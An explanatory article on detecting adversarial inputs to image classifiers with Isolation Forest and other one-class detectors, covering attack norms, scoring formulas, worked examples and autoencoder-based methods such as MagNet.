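# Detecting adversarial inputs with Isolation Forest and other one-class classifiers, and the effect of high-dimensional features

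## What is an adversarial input, and what does it mean to detect one from clean data alone?

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make the model get it wrong. The standard case is a photograph with small changes to its pixels. A person sees the same picture, but an image classifier gives it a different label. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) gives a similar definition of "adversarial example", the more common term in the literature, and notes that a human observer often does not notice the change at all.

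The owner of a model under attack, here called the target model, can try to make it answer correctly despite the alteration, or can put a detector in front of it to reject suspicious inputs. A one-class classifier is a detector fitted only to clean inputs, meaning ordinary inputs that nobody has altered to mislead the model, and it flags inputs unlike them. Isolation Forest, a well-known example, scores a point by how few random splits separate it from other points. The main attraction of such detectors is that they need no examples of attacks. They are usually criticized for weakening as the number of features describing each input grows, and an image can easily supply thousands.

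*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), a review of detection methods for image classifiers, defines an adversarial input formally. Given a model f and an input x, the attacker looks for an x′ such that ‖x′ − x‖ < ε and f(x′) ≠ f(x). The first condition keeps the altered input within a distance ε of the original. The second requires the model's prediction to change, so an altered image that the model still labels correctly is a failed attack.

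The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues then moved every pixel value up or down by 0.007, which in that network's units is the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

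### How large is the change?

The size of a change depends on how one measures it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list the three measures in common use, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square each change, add the squares, take the root. It can stay small when many pixels change a little.
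- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value. A limit on L∞ lets the attacker alter every pixel, each by no more than the limit.

Carlini and Wagner say plainly that none of these is a perfect measure of what people perceive as similar.

The measures can give very different sizes for the same change to an image. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. An attack that moves every number by 8 of the 255 brightness levels has an L∞ size of 0.031, but its L2 size is 0.031 × √3072, or about 1.74. Aldahdooh and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was right on 89.11% of clean test images. A one-step attack with an L∞ limit of 8 levels cut its accuracy to 14.45%, and another attack, limited to an L2 size of 0.25, cut it to 13.97%. The two attacks reduced accuracy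 by almost the same amount, but the second change is up to seven times smaller in Euclidean distance, so a detector that relies on that distance has a correspondingly smaller change to detect.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that such small changes work because their effects add up across many input dimensions. Suppose a model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results, and let m be the average magnitude of the weights. If the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε × m × n. The effect grows in proportion to n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. With 3,072 inputs, weights of magnitude 0.1 and ε = 0.01, the sum rises by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically move the sum by about 0.06. The adversarial change has a larger effect because of its direction, so its size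 alone may not distinguish it from a little harmless noise.

### The attacks that later results name

Five attacks recur in experiments on detection. Three of them work within a fixed limit on the size of the change:

- FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, takes one step: it computes the gradient of the model's loss (its measure of error) with respect to each pixel, then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
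- BIM, the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, repeats this with smaller steps and keeps the total within the limit.
- PGD, projected gradient descent, also takes many steps, and in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used, it starts from random points inside the allowed region and projects the image back into that region whenever a step leaves it.

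The other two look for the smallest change that does the job:

- DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, proposed as a way of measuring how robust a network is, treats the model as locally linear, steps towards the nearest decision boundary, and repeats until the label changes.
- The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that remains until the model prefers the wrong class, and it comes in versions for L0, L2 and L∞.

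Attacks that take more steps are more effective. At the same L∞ limit of 8 levels, Aldahdooh and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 model had 14.45% accuracy under single-step FGSM, 1.9% under multi-step BIM and 0.78% under PGD, which is also multi-step.

For detection, however, the difference between a fixed limit and a smallest sufficient change matters more. FGSM changes nearly every pixel by the full amount allowed, whether or not a smaller change would have worked. Carlini and Wagner point out that it was designed to be fast, not to find minimal changes. Experimenters have also often set the limit, ε, high. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the range from black to white, on MNIST, a collection of greyscale handwritten digits. Aldahdooh and colleagues found that their MNIST model was still 76.97% accurate when FGSM changed pixels by 32 grey levels, and that it took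 80 levels, nearly a third of the range, to bring accuracy down to 8.64%. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit, notes that a larger ε makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to see. A larger change is presumably easier for a detector to catch too, so a high detection rate against FGSM at a large ε is weak evidence that the detector would catch DeepFool or CW.

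### From an input to a decision

The detectors considered here first represent an input as a set of numbers, called features. These may be the raw pixels, the activations inside the target model, or numbers from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and rebuild it. The detector then computes a single anomaly score from the features, where higher means more unusual. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the input. Otherwise, the input goes on to the target model.

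Two rates describe how well the detector works at a given threshold. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Suppose five clean inputs score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.60, and four adversarial inputs score 0.38, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.70. With the threshold at 0.48, the detector flags three of the four adversarial inputs and one of the five clean ones, so the TPR is 75% and the FPR is 20%. With the threshold at 0.62, it no longer flags any clean inputs but misses a second adversarial input, so the TPR falls to 50% and the FPR to zero.

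Because the threshold is a choice, many papers report the AUROC (or AUC), which does not depend on it. The AUROC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random clean one. The example has 5 clean and 4 adversarial inputs, which make 20 pairs. The adversarial inputs score higher than 2, 4, 5 and 5 of the clean ones, or in 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 16/20 = 0.80. Random guessing gives 0.5. A detector with a respectable AUROC can still have a poor TPR at any FPR that a user would tolerate, as in this very small example, where the TPR is 50% at zero false alarms.

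The detection rate also depends on which inputs count as adversarial. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only successful attacks. On MNIST under 32 levels of FGSM, the model still labels about three in four altered images correctly, so a rate computed over all altered images would mostly measure how often the detector flags images that did not fool the model.

### Training with attacks and training without them

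A supervised detector learns from both clean and adversarial inputs, so building one requires clean data, a choice of attacks, and a way to run them against the target model or a stand-in for it. The simplest design in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues is an ordinary two-class classifier trained on clean and attacked images. A one-class detector requires only clean data, though someone has to be reasonably sure that the data is clean. Clean data is also enough to set the FPR. If 5% of held-out clean inputs exceed the threshold, the FPR should be about 5% on similar inputs later. Measuring the TPR requires trying an attack.

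One example of the second kind is NIC (neural-network invariant checking), which Aldahdooh and colleagues also describe. It fits one-class models to the activations of individual layers of the target model and to how activity passes from one layer to the next, then combines their outputs into a single decision. NIC uses no adversarial inputs in training. The argument for this approach is that a supervised detector depends on prior knowledge of the attacks, so it may fail on attacks absent from its training data.

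The word "unsupervised" means different things in research on adversarial inputs and research on outliers. Aldahdooh and colleagues, like other writers on adversarial inputs, call a detector "unsupervised" if it trains on clean data alone. Angiulli (2019), in *CFOF*, a paper on outlier scores in high dimensions, uses the word for methods that score the objects of a single data set without labels, so the outliers may be among the data the method learns from. He calls methods that train only on normal examples "semi-supervised", or one-class classifiers. "Unsupervised" accuracies from the two literatures may therefore describe different tasks. "One-class" is the less ambiguous term for training on clean data alone.

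### What a one-class detector has to assume

A supervised detector can use any consistent difference between clean and adversarial inputs, but a one-class detector can use a difference only if it makes the adversarial inputs unusual, compared with clean data, in the chosen features. If attacks always pushed some feature very close to its clean average, a supervised detector could learn that pattern, while a one-class detector would score those inputs as especially normal.

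Being misclassified does not make an input unusual. The CIFAR-10 model above misclassifies 10.89% of the 10,000 clean test images, and a good detector should let nearly all of these pass. Similarly, an adversarial input may lie just across a decision boundary in a region full of clean data. The error shows where the target model's boundaries lie, but is little evidence of how rare such inputs are.

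There is some reason to think the assumption often holds. Goodfellow and colleagues say that classifiers work well on natural data but fail at points with low probability under the data distribution, which are the points a one-class detector should flag. Gurevicius (2025) is more doubtful in *Adversarial examples, theory and evidence in computer vision*, a master's thesis that treats adversarial inputs as a type of anomaly. Some anomalies lie at the edge of the normal data and others are enclosed by it, and methods that are good at finding the first kind tend to be bad at finding the second. Gurevicius also argues that statistical and distance-based detectors should be weak here because most attacks change the input only slightly. This argument rests mainly on how the methods work, and partly on an earlier experiment with small FGSM changes.

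How well a detector works depends heavily on its features. Suppose a feature is normally distributed over clean inputs, and the detector flags the top 5%. If an attack raises the feature by a fifth of a standard deviation, the TPR is about 7%, barely above the 5% FPR, and the AUROC is 0.56. If it raises the feature by three standard deviations, the TPR is about 91% and the AUROC is 0.98. The same attack could shift a pixel by the smaller amount and an activation deep inside the target model by the larger one, because a change that flips the label has to become large somewhere between the pixels and the output.

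Even a large shift in the activations may leave them where those of another class normally lie. Some detectors therefore compare an input with clean data from the class that the target model predicted. One method in the review by Aldahdooh and colleagues looks for inputs that are "too atypical" of that class. The altered panda photograph may be very unusual among clean photographs of gibbons even if it is ordinary among clean photographs in general.

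### What the attacker knows

An attacker may know about the target model, the detector, or both. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs, or attack a substitute model and hope that the result transfers. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish three levels of knowledge about the detector: none, limited, and perfect. An attacker with limited knowledge knows the features and the type of detector, but not its training data or exact design.

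An attacker with no knowledge of the detector optimises only against the target model, so the result may or may not look unusual. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and takes it into account. The altered input must then fool the target model, stay within the limit on the size of the change, and also keep its anomaly score below the threshold. If such inputs exist, we can learn little about how hard they are to find from the detector's TPR against attackers who never looked for them.

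The review compares detectors against an attacker who doesn't know the detection method, so its detection rates apply to that case. The review also summarises an earlier study, led by Carlini, that tested ten detectors against attacks designed to evade them. New loss functions were enough to break all ten, including a detector fitted only to clean data.

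## How does an Isolation Forest decide that an input is unusual?

Isolation Forest splits the data with random cuts, which take fewer steps to isolate a point with empty space around it than a point close to many others. Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced the method in *Isolation Forest* (2008) as an alternative to detectors that build a profile of normal data and then look for points that do not fit it. In one of their figures, reproduced in a University of Bucharest lecture, isolating an ordinary point takes 12 random cuts and isolating an outlier takes only 4.

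### Building the trees

The cuts form a binary tree, which grows as follows:

1. Draw a random subsample of the training data, usually 256 points.
2. Pick one feature at random.
3. Pick a split value at random, uniformly between the smallest and the largest value of that feature among the points in the current branch.
4. Send the points below the split value to the left and the others to the right.
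5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on each side. Stop when a branch holds a single point, when all its points are identical, or when the tree reaches a depth limit.

The procedure then repeats with a new subsample. *A Meta-level Analysis of Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022) lists the usual settings as about 100 trees and a depth limit equal to the logarithm of the subsample size, rounded up. In base 2, the limit for 256 points is 8. Weka, an open-source machine-learning toolkit, defaults to 100 trees and subsamples of 256 points in its *IsolationForest* implementation.

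The trees resemble those of a random forest, a common classification method, but they use no labels. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that a random forest searches for the feature and split value that best separate the labelled classes, while an isolation tree picks both at random. A single tree therefore gives a very noisy estimate of how unusual a point is, so the method averages over many trees. Some noise remains even with 100 trees. In *RIFT*, Szalai and Horváth (2026) ran Isolation Forest with ten random seeds on a large collection of benchmark data sets, and its AUROC varied with a standard deviation of about 2% of the mean.

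Subsampling keeps the trees small and reduces computation. It also helps when the training data contains a tight cluster of anomalies. The full cluster could look like a dense normal region, but a small subsample includes only a few of its points. This second benefit matters less for a one-class detector, whose training data should contain no anomalies.

### From path length to score

The path length h(x) is the number of splits that a point x passes on its way from the top of a tree to the leaf where it ends up. E(h(x)) is the average over all trees. This average is hard to interpret alone, because larger subsamples take more splits to pull apart, so the score compares it with a typical value c(n):

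s(x) = 2^(−E(h(x)) / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n−1) − 2(n−1)/n

Here n is the number of points used to build each tree, and H(k) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, which is roughly ln(k) + 0.577. The formula for c(n) gives the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree. Cao and colleagues note that isolation trees have the same structure, so c(n) can be used to estimate their average path length. The estimate is exact for evenly spaced points on a single feature, where the next cut is equally likely to land in any gap. For 256 points, c(n) is about 10.2.

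A point that takes the typical number of splits to isolate scores 0.5. The score rises towards 1 with fewer splits and falls towards 0 with more.

With 256 points, the depth limit of 8 is below the typical path length of 10.2, so many ordinary points still share a leaf with others when the tree stops growing. The standard remedy is to add c(m) to the path length when the leaf holds m points, as an estimate of the splits that the tree left out. *Extended Isolation Forest* (Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner, 2018) describes a simpler rule, which gives such points the maximum depth. Taken literally, that rule would prevent any point from scoring below 2^(−8/10.2), or about 0.58, so scores would no longer centre on 0.5.

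### A worked example

Consider a data set with one feature and four points: 0, 1, 2 and 10. Suppose that every tree uses all four points and grows until each point is alone. The first cut falls somewhere between 0 and 10, with every position equally likely, so there are three cases:

- With probability 0.8, the cut falls between 2 and 10. The point 10 is then alone after one split. The point 1 is still between 0 and 2 and needs two more splits, so its path length is 3.
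- With probability 0.1, the cut falls between 0 and 1, which leaves 1, 2 and 10 together. The next cut falls between 2 and 10 with probability 8/9 and between 1 and 2 with probability 1/9. The average path length is 2.11 for the point 10 and 2.89 for the point 1.
- With probability 0.1, the cut falls between 1 and 2. This leaves two pairs, and every point has a path length of 2.

The expected path length of 10 is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.11 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.21, and that of 1 is 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 2.89 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.89. With c(4) = 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) − 6/4 = 2.17, the four scores are:

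| Point | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 2.89 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.21 | 0.68 |

These scores use the exact harmonic number. The logarithmic approximation gives c(4) = 1.85, which would lower the score of the point 10 to 0.64 and the score of the point 1 to 0.34. At 256 points, the two versions of c(n) differ by less than 0.01.

*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (2025) avoids listing the cases by modelling the growth of a tree as a random walk, which gives a closed formula for the expected path length on one feature. Szalai and Horváth give a simpler proof and a geometric reading of the formula. Each gap between neighbouring points contributes its length divided by the distance from x to the gap's far end, and the expected path length is the sum of these contributions. For the point 10 this gives 8/8 +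 1/9 + 1/10 = 1.21. A gap adds a split to the path of x only if the first cut between x and the gap's far end lands in that gap, and the chance of this is the gap's share of that distance. Distant clusters therefore add very little to the path, because their gaps are small compared with their distance from x. Multiplying all values by a constant doesn't change the result, so a feature's units don't affect Isolation Forest.

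The formula applies only to a single feature. With several features, the result depends on how all the points are arranged, and there is no comparably simple formula.

### What changes when the training data is clean

In the example, the outlier was one of the points used to build the trees. In the doctoral thesis *Anomaly detection using isolation*, Liu (2017) explains that the method works because anomalies are few and different from other data, which makes them easy to isolate. A one-class detector has no anomalies in its training data, but Liu, Ting and Zhou report in their abstract that Isolation Forest works well in this situation too.

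An Isolation Forest trained only on clean data can give an unusual new input a higher score because points at the edge of the data have short paths. Suppose the trees contain only the clean points 0, 1 and 2, and 10 arrives later as a new input. Every split value lies between 0 and 2, so 10 goes right at each split and ends in the same leaf as 2. Its expected path length is therefore 1.5 and its score is 0.54, the same as for 2. This is higher than the score of 0.44 for the point 1, but a new value of 1,000 would also score 0.54.

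With a single feature, an input outside the clean range therefore cannot score higher than the most extreme clean point. With several features, it can score higher if it is extreme on more of them at once than any clean input was. This limit on the score does little harm if the detector's owner is willing to reject the most extreme clean inputs too, but it makes the score a poor guide to how far outside the clean data an input lies.

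### Setting the threshold

One option is to flag inputs that score above a fixed threshold, but this can produce many false positives. *Isolation Mondrian Forest for Batch and Online Anomaly Detection* (2020) suggests that 0.5 may be a proper threshold, which has some appeal because that score corresponds to the typical path length, but plenty of ordinary points have shorter paths. For example, none of the evenly spaced points 0, 1, 2 and 3 is unusual, yet the two end points each have an expected path length of 1.83 and a score of 0.56, so half of the data would be flagged. With 256 evenly spaced points and fully grown trees, about a third would be flagged. Few users could accept that false positive rate, and it would be different for data distributed differently.

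The other option is to choose what share of the training data to flag, usually called the "contamination". If the contamination is 5%, the threshold is the score that 5% of the training points exceed. The name comes from the method's original use on unlabelled data, where the user guesses what share of the points are anomalies. Seldon's *Isolation Forest*, the documentation of an outlier detection library, describes a similar procedure in which the user supplies a batch of normal and anomalous data and the approximate percentage that is normal.

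On clean training data every flagged point is a false alarm, so the contamination is in effect a chosen false positive rate. If it is set to zero, MATLAB's detector uses the highest training score as its threshold and flags only inputs that score above it. With a single feature, such a detector would never flag an input beyond the clean range, however extreme, because of the ceiling described above.

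The false positive rate on new inputs can differ from the chosen one. In *Nowhere to Hide*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) fitted an Isolation Forest of 100 trees to 400 clean images, each described by two features. On CIFAR-10, they report the same false positive rate of 10.0% against every attack, since the attack doesn't affect the scores of clean images. On ImageNet, which contains larger photographs, the detector caught every adversarial image made with FGSM, but only 78% of the images it flagged were adversarial. With 50 clean and 50 adversarial test images, this works out at 14 false alarms, a false positive rate of 28%. Both test sets are small, so neither rate is precise, but the gap is a good reason to check the threshold on clean inputs that weren't used in training.

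### Other one-class detectors

Four other methods often appear as alternatives to Isolation Forest. They differ in what they optimise and in the shape of the region they classify as clean.

#### One-class SVM

The one-class support vector machine, or one-class SVM, represents each input x as a vector φ(x), usually in a space with many more dimensions. It looks for a flat boundary in that space that has most of the clean data on one side and the origin on the other, as far from the origin as possible. For N training points, it chooses a direction w, an offset ρ and a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each point to minimise

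½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/(νN)) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ for every i.

A one-class SVM flags x if its score w·φ(x) is below the threshold ρ. A training point on the wrong side of this boundary has positive slack. The setting ν caps the share of such points, so it plays much the same role as contamination in an Isolation Forest.

The method needs only the products φ(x)·φ(y), which a simple function called a kernel gives without computing φ(x) itself. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), which turns w·φ(x) into a weighted sum of smooth bumps centred on training points. The clean region is wherever this sum is at least ρ. It can have almost any shape, including several separate pieces, but the shape depends heavily on γ. A large γ makes the bumps narrow, so the region shrinks to small patches around individual training points, while a small γ produces one smooth region.

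#### Support vector data description

Support vector data description (SVDD) looks for the smallest ball that contains most of the clean data. It chooses a centre a, a radius R and slacks ξᵢ ≥ 0 to minimise

R² + C Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ for every i,

and flags x if ‖φ(x) − a‖² > R². The constant C sets the price of leaving a training point outside. If φ leaves the inputs as they are, the clean region is an actual ball, which suits round data and wastes a lot of space around long, thin data. With a Gaussian kernel, SVDD can follow irregular shapes, and for C = 1/(νN) it finds the same region as the one-class SVM.

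#### Local outlier factor

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the surroundings of a point are with how crowded the surroundings of its neighbours are. Let N(x) be the k nearest training points to x. The calculation has three steps:

- The reachability distance from x to a neighbour o is the ordinary distance between them or the distance from o to its own k-th nearest neighbour, whichever is larger.
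- The local density of x is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from x to the points in N(x).
- LOF(x) is the average local density of the points in N(x), divided by the local density of x.

A value near 1 means that x is about as crowded as its neighbours, and LOF flags x if the value is above a threshold. The clean region can have any shape and can be tight around dense clusters and loose around sparse ones, which a single global distance limit cannot achieve.

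#### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far x lies from the mean μ of the clean data, in units that depend on the direction:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a single feature, D is the number of standard deviations from the mean. The detector flags x if D(x) exceeds a limit, so the clean region is always one ellipsoid, which can be long, thin and tilted but not bent, hollow or in two pieces. The covariance matrix for the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image also has about 4.7 million separate entries to estimate.

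#### How the alternatives treat the same example

With the clean points 0, 1 and 2 as training data, an input of 10 has a Mahalanobis distance of 9 and an LOF (with k = 2) of about 5.0. For an input of 1,000, the distance is 999 and the LOF is about 580. Neither score has a ceiling, whereas Isolation Forest's score stayed at 0.54 for both inputs. The score of a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel also levels off, because all the bumps fade to zero far from the data, but the SVM still flags these inputs.

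Clean training data matters most for the Mahalanobis distance. If 10 is among the training points, it shifts the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation, so its distance falls from 9 to about 1.5. Isolation Forest instead rates 10 as more unusual when it is in the training data, scoring it 0.68, compared with 0.54 when it is not.

Most published comparisons leave the anomalies in the training data, which is a reason to treat them with caution. Szalai and Horváth ran several detectors this way on benchmark data sets, using default settings. On data sets with at most 20,000 points and 500 features, the mean AUROC was 0.756 for Isolation Forest, 0.734 for the one-class SVM and 0.648 for LOF. The results varied widely between data sets. On "letter", LOF reached 0.896 and Isolation Forest 0.636, while on "musk" LOF reached 0.560 and Isolation Forest had a perfect score.

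When they tested synthetic data in which the anomalies formed one tight cluster, LOF fell to 0.365 and Isolation Forest reached 0.956. Ting (2010) had earlier explained this kind of failure in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*. Anomalies that lie close together have a high density, so methods based on distance or density classify them as normal. But this happens only if the anomalies are in the training data. An LOF detector fitted to clean inputs compares each adversarial input with clean neighbours, so this argument mostly does not apply.

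### What axis-parallel cuts miss

Each split in an isolation tree tests one feature, so every leaf is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Averaging over 100 trees can in principle make the clean region quite irregular, but its shape is still biased towards the directions of the axes.

Hariri and colleagues demonstrated this with maps of the score over two features. The map for a round cloud of points centred on (0, 0) should consist of circles, but bands of low scores ran outwards from the cloud along both axes. A point near (4, 0) shares its second coordinate with most of the data, so many more cuts pass near it than near a point at about (3, 3), even though both are well outside the cloud. With two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands crossed and produced "ghost" clusters near (0, 0) and (10, 10), where there was no data. When the data followed a wave, the map showed one rectangular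 block, and an anomaly between two crests would have received a very low score. Their remedy, Extended Isolation Forest, cuts the data along random slopes.

Correlated features cause trouble for the same reason. Suppose two features are always equal in clean data, and the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The new input (3, 0) breaks this pattern, although each of its values is ordinary on its own. A split on the first feature always puts it on the side with the larger values, and a split on the second always puts it on the side with the smaller ones. In either case it is at an end of the remaining points, as (3, 3) is, so its expected path length is 1.83 and its score is 0.56, the same as for the clean points (0, 0) and (3, 3).

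The correlation does affect the forest's scores, since (3, 0) scores higher than the two points in the middle. With more training points, (3, 0) would score higher than a larger share of them. But it could never stand out from the clean points at the two ends, and an input that broke the pattern less severely could score even lower.

The Mahalanobis distance handles this case much better. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the centre, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 8.9. If the clean data is normally distributed, about 12% of it has a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 2), and practically none has a larger one than (2, −2).

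Some patterns defeat both methods. Dhouib, Wilms and Boes (2023), in *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests*, scattered 127 points over the surface of a sphere, with a little noise, and put a single anomaly at its centre. The anomaly is obvious when all the features are considered together, but ordinary points overlap it if any feature is left out. Over a hundred repetitions, the AUROC of the standard Isolation Forest broke down once there were more than two features. The Mahalanobis distance would do worse, because the centre of the sphere is the mean of the data and so gets the lowest possible score. LOF, or a one-class SVM with a narrow enough kernel, could in principle represent the empty space inside the sphere.

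Such problems are likely with raw pixels. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, and FGSM moves each pixel up or down by the same small amount, whether or not its neighbours move the same way. Almost every pixel stays within its normal range, so much of the evidence of the attack is in how the pixels vary together. An Isolation Forest is poorly suited to using that evidence because it splits on one pixel at a time.

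## What can an autoencoder tell a one-class detector?

An autoencoder can compress the thousands of pixel values in an image into a few numbers that depend on how the pixels vary together, which an Isolation Forest on raw pixels mostly misses. Its encoder turns the input x into these numbers, called the latent code, and its decoder turns the code into a copy of x. Training adjusts both parts to make the copies as close as possible to the originals, usually by minimising the mean squared error. The network cannot copy every possible image exactly, so it has to rely on regularities in its training data. If that data is clean, the autoencoder should copy clean images well and other images less well.

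A one-class detector can take three kinds of feature from an autoencoder:

- **Reconstruction error** is the difference between x and its copy.
- **Hidden activations** are the numbers inside the network, including the latent code.
- **Prediction distance** is how far the target model's output changes when it receives the copy instead of x.

The autoencoder usually reconstructs the image, but one can also train a separate autoencoder on the activations of each layer of the target model.

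### A small example

In the earlier example, the two features are always equal in clean data, and the clean points are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). An autoencoder with a single hidden number could encode a point as the average of its two values and decode that number into two equal values. It would reproduce every clean point with zero error. The input (3, 0), which an Isolation Forest scored the same as (0, 0) and (3, 3), would become (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 4.5.

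The latent code of (3, 0) is 1.5, which is in the middle of the clean codes, so a detector that used only the code would rate this input as especially normal. The input (10, 10) is the opposite case, with no reconstruction error but a very unusual code.

Suppose also that the target model labels a point "high" if its first feature exceeds 2, and "low" otherwise. An attacker who wants to turn "low" into "high" can barely cross the boundary or go far beyond it:

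| Input | Copy | Squared error | Label of input | Label of copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean point (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 | low | low |
| Small change, from (1.9, 1.9) to (2.05, 1.9) | (1.975, 1.975) | 0.011 | high | low |
| Large change, from (1, 1) to (5, 1) | (3, 3) | 8 | high | high |

The small change hardly raises the reconstruction error, but copying removes enough of the change to bring the point back across the boundary, so the prediction changes. The large change causes a large error, but half of the change remains after copying, so the label stays wrong and the prediction distance is zero. Real autoencoders never copy clean images perfectly, so an error as small as 0.011 could easily fall within the usual range for clean images.

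### MagNet: testing the copy and the prediction

*MagNet* (Meng, 2017) proposed a reconstruction test and a prediction test as part of a defence for image classifiers. The reconstruction test is based on the idea that clean images lie on the data manifold, a small part of the space of all possible pixel arrangements. Meng uses the reconstruction error to estimate how far an input is from the manifold, and sets the threshold so that the test flags no more than a chosen share of clean validation images.

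The result depends on the norm used to add up the errors. The L1 norm, the sum of the absolute differences, gives weight to small errors spread over many pixels, while norms with a higher exponent respond more to the largest errors. Meng used one L1 detector and one L2 detector on MNIST.

The prediction test is meant for adversarial images with small reconstruction errors. If P and Q are the target model's class probabilities for the input and its copy, the test computes their Jensen-Shannon divergence:

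JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = (P + Q)/2 and KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ)

The divergence is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. However, it can miss a large change if the model is very confident. Suppose one class leads another by 30 in the model's raw scores, and copying the image halves this lead to 15. The leading class has a probability within a millionth of 1 in both cases. Meng therefore divides the raw scores by a "temperature" T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 10, the leading class's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.82. In Meng's experiments, a low temperature worked better against attacks that only just changed the label, and a high temperature worked better against attacks that made the model confident in the wrong label.

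Results from Aldahdooh and colleagues support the idea that the two tests suit different attacks. They ran MagNet with only its reconstruction test, at a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.77% on CIFAR-10. When FGSM could change each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels, the test caught 0.72% of the adversarial images, which is no better than chance. It caught 3.11% at 16 levels and 100% at 32.

They also tested feature squeezing, which measures a prediction distance without an autoencoder. It simplifies the image by reducing the number of colour levels or smoothing it, then checks how much the target model's output changes. With an FPR of 5.07%, it caught 73.59% of PGD images with an L2 limit of 0.25 but 45.36% with a limit of 0.5. Against PGD with an L∞ limit of 16 levels, which allows much larger changes to the image, it caught 0.2%.

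MagNet's own published accuracies are much higher, but they measure more than detection. MagNet also has a "reformer", which replaces the target model's input with an autoencoder's copy. Meng counts an adversarial image as handled correctly if a detector flags it or the target model labels the reformed copy correctly. The tests also include altered images that never fooled the model. On MNIST, the undefended model was still 96.8% accurate under the weakest FGSM attack, so MagNet's 100% was a gain of only 3.2 percentage points.

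MagNet improved accuracy much more on stronger attacks. On CIFAR-10, the L2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) reduced the undefended model's accuracy to zero, and MagNet raised it to 93.7%. MagNet's lowest accuracy against any attack was 76.3%, for an iterative attack with an L2 limit of 0.25. Accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%, partly because the detectors rejected some of them.

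Neither the reformer nor the detectors work well alone. Raising the CW attack's confidence setting makes the wrong class win by a larger margin but requires a larger change to the image. As Meng raised it on CIFAR-10, the reformer became less effective and the detectors more effective. Overall accuracy dipped at intermediate settings, where many changes were too large to undo but still too small to detect, though it remained above 80%.

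### Scanning the hidden activations

Cintas, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks via Subset Scanning of Autoencoder Activations and Reconstruction Error*, looked for attacks inside the autoencoder. A hidden layer can have thousands of units, and an attack may affect many of them slightly without making any single one look unusual. Their method therefore searches for the group of units that is most unusual when taken together:

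1. Run 7,000 clean images through the autoencoder and record the activation of every unit in a layer.
2. For a new image, give each unit a p-value, which is roughly the share of clean images that activated the unit at least as strongly.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. For each k, calculate k × ln(1/p), where p is the k-th smallest p-value.
4. Use the largest result as the anomaly score.

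The formula in step 3 comes from the Berk-Jones statistic, N × KL(Nₐ/N, α), which compares the observed share of p-values below a level α with α, the share expected by chance. When every unit in the group is below α, the observed share is 1 and the statistic reduces to N × ln(1/α). Sorting the p-values makes the search feasible. A layer with J units has 2^J possible groups, but the best one always consists of the k units with the smallest p-values, for some k, so the method only checks J groups.

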